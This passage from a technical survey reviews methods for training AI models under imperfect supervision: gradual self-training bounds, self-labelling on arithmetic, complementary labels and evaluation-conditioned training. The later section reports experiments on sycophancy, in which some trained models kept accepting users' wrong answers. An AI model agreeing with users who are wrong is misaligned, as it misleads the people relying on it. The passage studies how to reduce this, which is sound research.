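new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error.

Here ρ measures how far examples move in one step, 1/R is the target margin between the examples and the classifier's boundary, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new batch. The limit applies only if ρ is smaller than 1/R.

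The bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2, and by 2.5 if examples move by a fifth of the margin. With a factor of 2.5, and ignoring sampling error, the final loss after T steps is at most 2.5^(T+1) times the starting loss, or about 98 times after four steps. A starting loss of 0.1% could then grow to 9.8%, and one of 1% could grow to 98%, in which case the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

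This is a worst case, but Kumar and his colleagues constructed an example in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If the problems don't change between rounds, however, the loss grows at most linearly, so a starting loss of 1% can reach no more than 5% after four rounds. Errors need not build up at all if each class forms a round cloud of points, the shifts are small, and the first classifier is nearly ideal.

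Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, made different assumptions and proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the starting error, Δ is the average size of a step and n is the number of examples in each batch. TΔ is the total distance covered, so cutting the same path into smaller steps doesn't reduce it. Extra steps increase the third term and reduce the fourth, so there is a best number of steps.

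The intermediate problems also have to be of intermediate difficulty. In another test with rotated digits, Kumar and colleagues gradually changed the mix of digits instead of the angle of rotation. Each batch contained fewer upright digits and more digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees than the one before, with none in between. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the direct method. A developer who adds a larger share of very hard problems each round, without any of medium difficulty, may have the same trouble.

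In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small models on short arithmetic problems with correct answers. In each round after that, they had the models label slightly longer, harder problems and trained them on their own answers.

Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers dropped answers that were much shorter than the longest in the batch. With that filter, a model that had seen true labels only for numbers of up to 10 digits was more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits.

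For multiplication, the researchers trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the labels on five-digit by six-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, models that started with five-digit numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy on nine-digit ones.

These are the most encouraging results for chains because training used no true labels after the first round. But arithmetic suits the method unusually well because longer problems repeat the steps of shorter ones, and the five models tended to make different mistakes, so voting could catch them.

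### Ruling out wrong answers

People who can't solve a problem may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the cause isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes collecting such judgements, known as complementary labels.

Each question has K possible answers, each with its own specialist. The developer asks a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer they specialize in is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one answer. With yes/no problems like those in the pool, ruling out one answer identifies the other, so the method is useful only when there are three or more possible answers.

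The developer can use these labels to estimate a model's accuracy, A, without knowing the right answers. Let q be the share of questions on which the model's answer avoids the ruled-out option. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, any of which is equally likely to have been ruled out, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This gives

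q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one ordinary label, where K is the number of answer options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four for a model with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions.

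The experiments showed the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 78.0% according to the full answer key. Estimates averaged 78.3% from 300 ordinary labels and 77.0% from 300 complementary ones, but the complementary estimates varied about seven times as much between runs. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, complementary labels alone gave an estimate of 10.8% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, too imprecise to be useful. Combining both kinds of label usually gave more stable estimates than either alone.

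Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for good ways to organise calls to a language model. They normally score each design by its accuracy on questions with known answers, but the researchers used complementary labels to score the designs instead. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science, maths and medical abstracts. The researchers tried two versions of the score and reported the better result, which may slightly overstate how well the method works. They didn't train a model's parameters on these labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about the student in the proposal.

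The researchers generated the complementary labels from answer keys, so every ruled-out option was wrong. Real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer, and the formula magnifies these mistakes. In the four-option example, if 10% of the complementary labels rule out the right answer, the model avoids the ruled-out option only 84% of the time, and its estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 52%. Yin and colleagues suggest adapting existing methods for biased or noisy complementary labels, but they haven't tested this. Open-ended problems with no fixed list of answers would need a different approach.

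### Telling the student how labels were produced

A developer can also keep the doubtful labels and describe where they came from. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a line to each training prompt that describes the evaluator behind the feedback. When the trained student is used, the line describes a better evaluator than any in training. This is meant to teach the student how feedback depends on the evaluator, so that it can work out what a better one would want.

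The developer might mark the pool's labels on hard problems as coming from a supervisor who is right 60% of the time, then tell the student during use that the supervisor is always right. The student learns p(ỹ | x, z), where z is the description, for the descriptions in the training set, but the developer needs it for a z that never appears there. The training data now includes hard problems, but it still lacks good supervision of them.

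Harris and colleagues first tested the method on political writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on texts written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and described the viewpoint in each prompt. At test time, they asked for an unbiased viewpoint, which had never appeared in training. A language model judged the responses even-handed for 64.8% of paired political prompts, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without descriptions. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave 49.4%, so the improvement came from matching each description to the right text.

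The other test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training sometimes rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, and the training prompts gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage from 33% to 100%. When the model was used after training, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%.

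The model's accuracy was 73.8% with descriptions and 51.5% without them, and its rate of wrongly accepting answers fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. However, the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. A developer who couldn't check the answers might not know which kind of run they had.

One objection the researchers discuss is that the description of how feedback was produced may be inaccurate, and the student could learn its errors. They reply that writing such a description is easier than producing feedback that captures exactly what people want. Another objection is that the student may discount a description of an ideal evaluator because it has learned that no such evaluator exists. The researchers expect the description to influence the student at least somewhat, but say they are uncertain.

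### Dropping, down-weighting or describing

The three ways of treating a doubtful label differ most when the supervisor is consistently wrong. Suppose it always gives the same wrong answer to one kind of trick question. If the developer drops those labels, the student must rely on what it learned from other problems. If the developer gives them less weight, they still favor the wrong answer and no other label contradicts them, so a student that trains for long enough may learn it anyway. If the developer describes the supervisor, the student learns the wrong answer from labels at full weight, but it may also learn that the answer is specific to that supervisor.

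A wrong label can still get a high weight when weights are based on agreement. In the method that Guo and Yang tested, an answer the supervisor gives every time has a weight of 1, so the supervisor's most consistent mistakes count the most. If five answers split two, two and one, the weights are about 0.42 for each of the common answers and 0.16 for the rare one. According to Guo and Yang, weighting uses all the data but may slow training, while filtering leaves the training procedure unchanged and so keeps it more stable.

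Harris and colleagues didn't compare their method with dropping labels or giving them less weight, but their results allow a rough comparison with dropping. Every text in the political experiment was slanted, so a perfect filter would have removed them all and left the original model. When asked to be unbiased, the original model was even-handed 82.0% of the time, compared with 64.8% with the new method, although the original model also refused more requests. Describing the labels limited the harm from biased training data but didn't remove it.

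In the sycophancy experiment, training on the described labels did better than no training, which left accuracy at only 52.6%. But in about half the training examples, the stated suggestibility was below 67%, so rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it. A developer who knew the suggestibility scores could have trained on only those examples. Harris and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear whether the descriptions were better than a simple filter.
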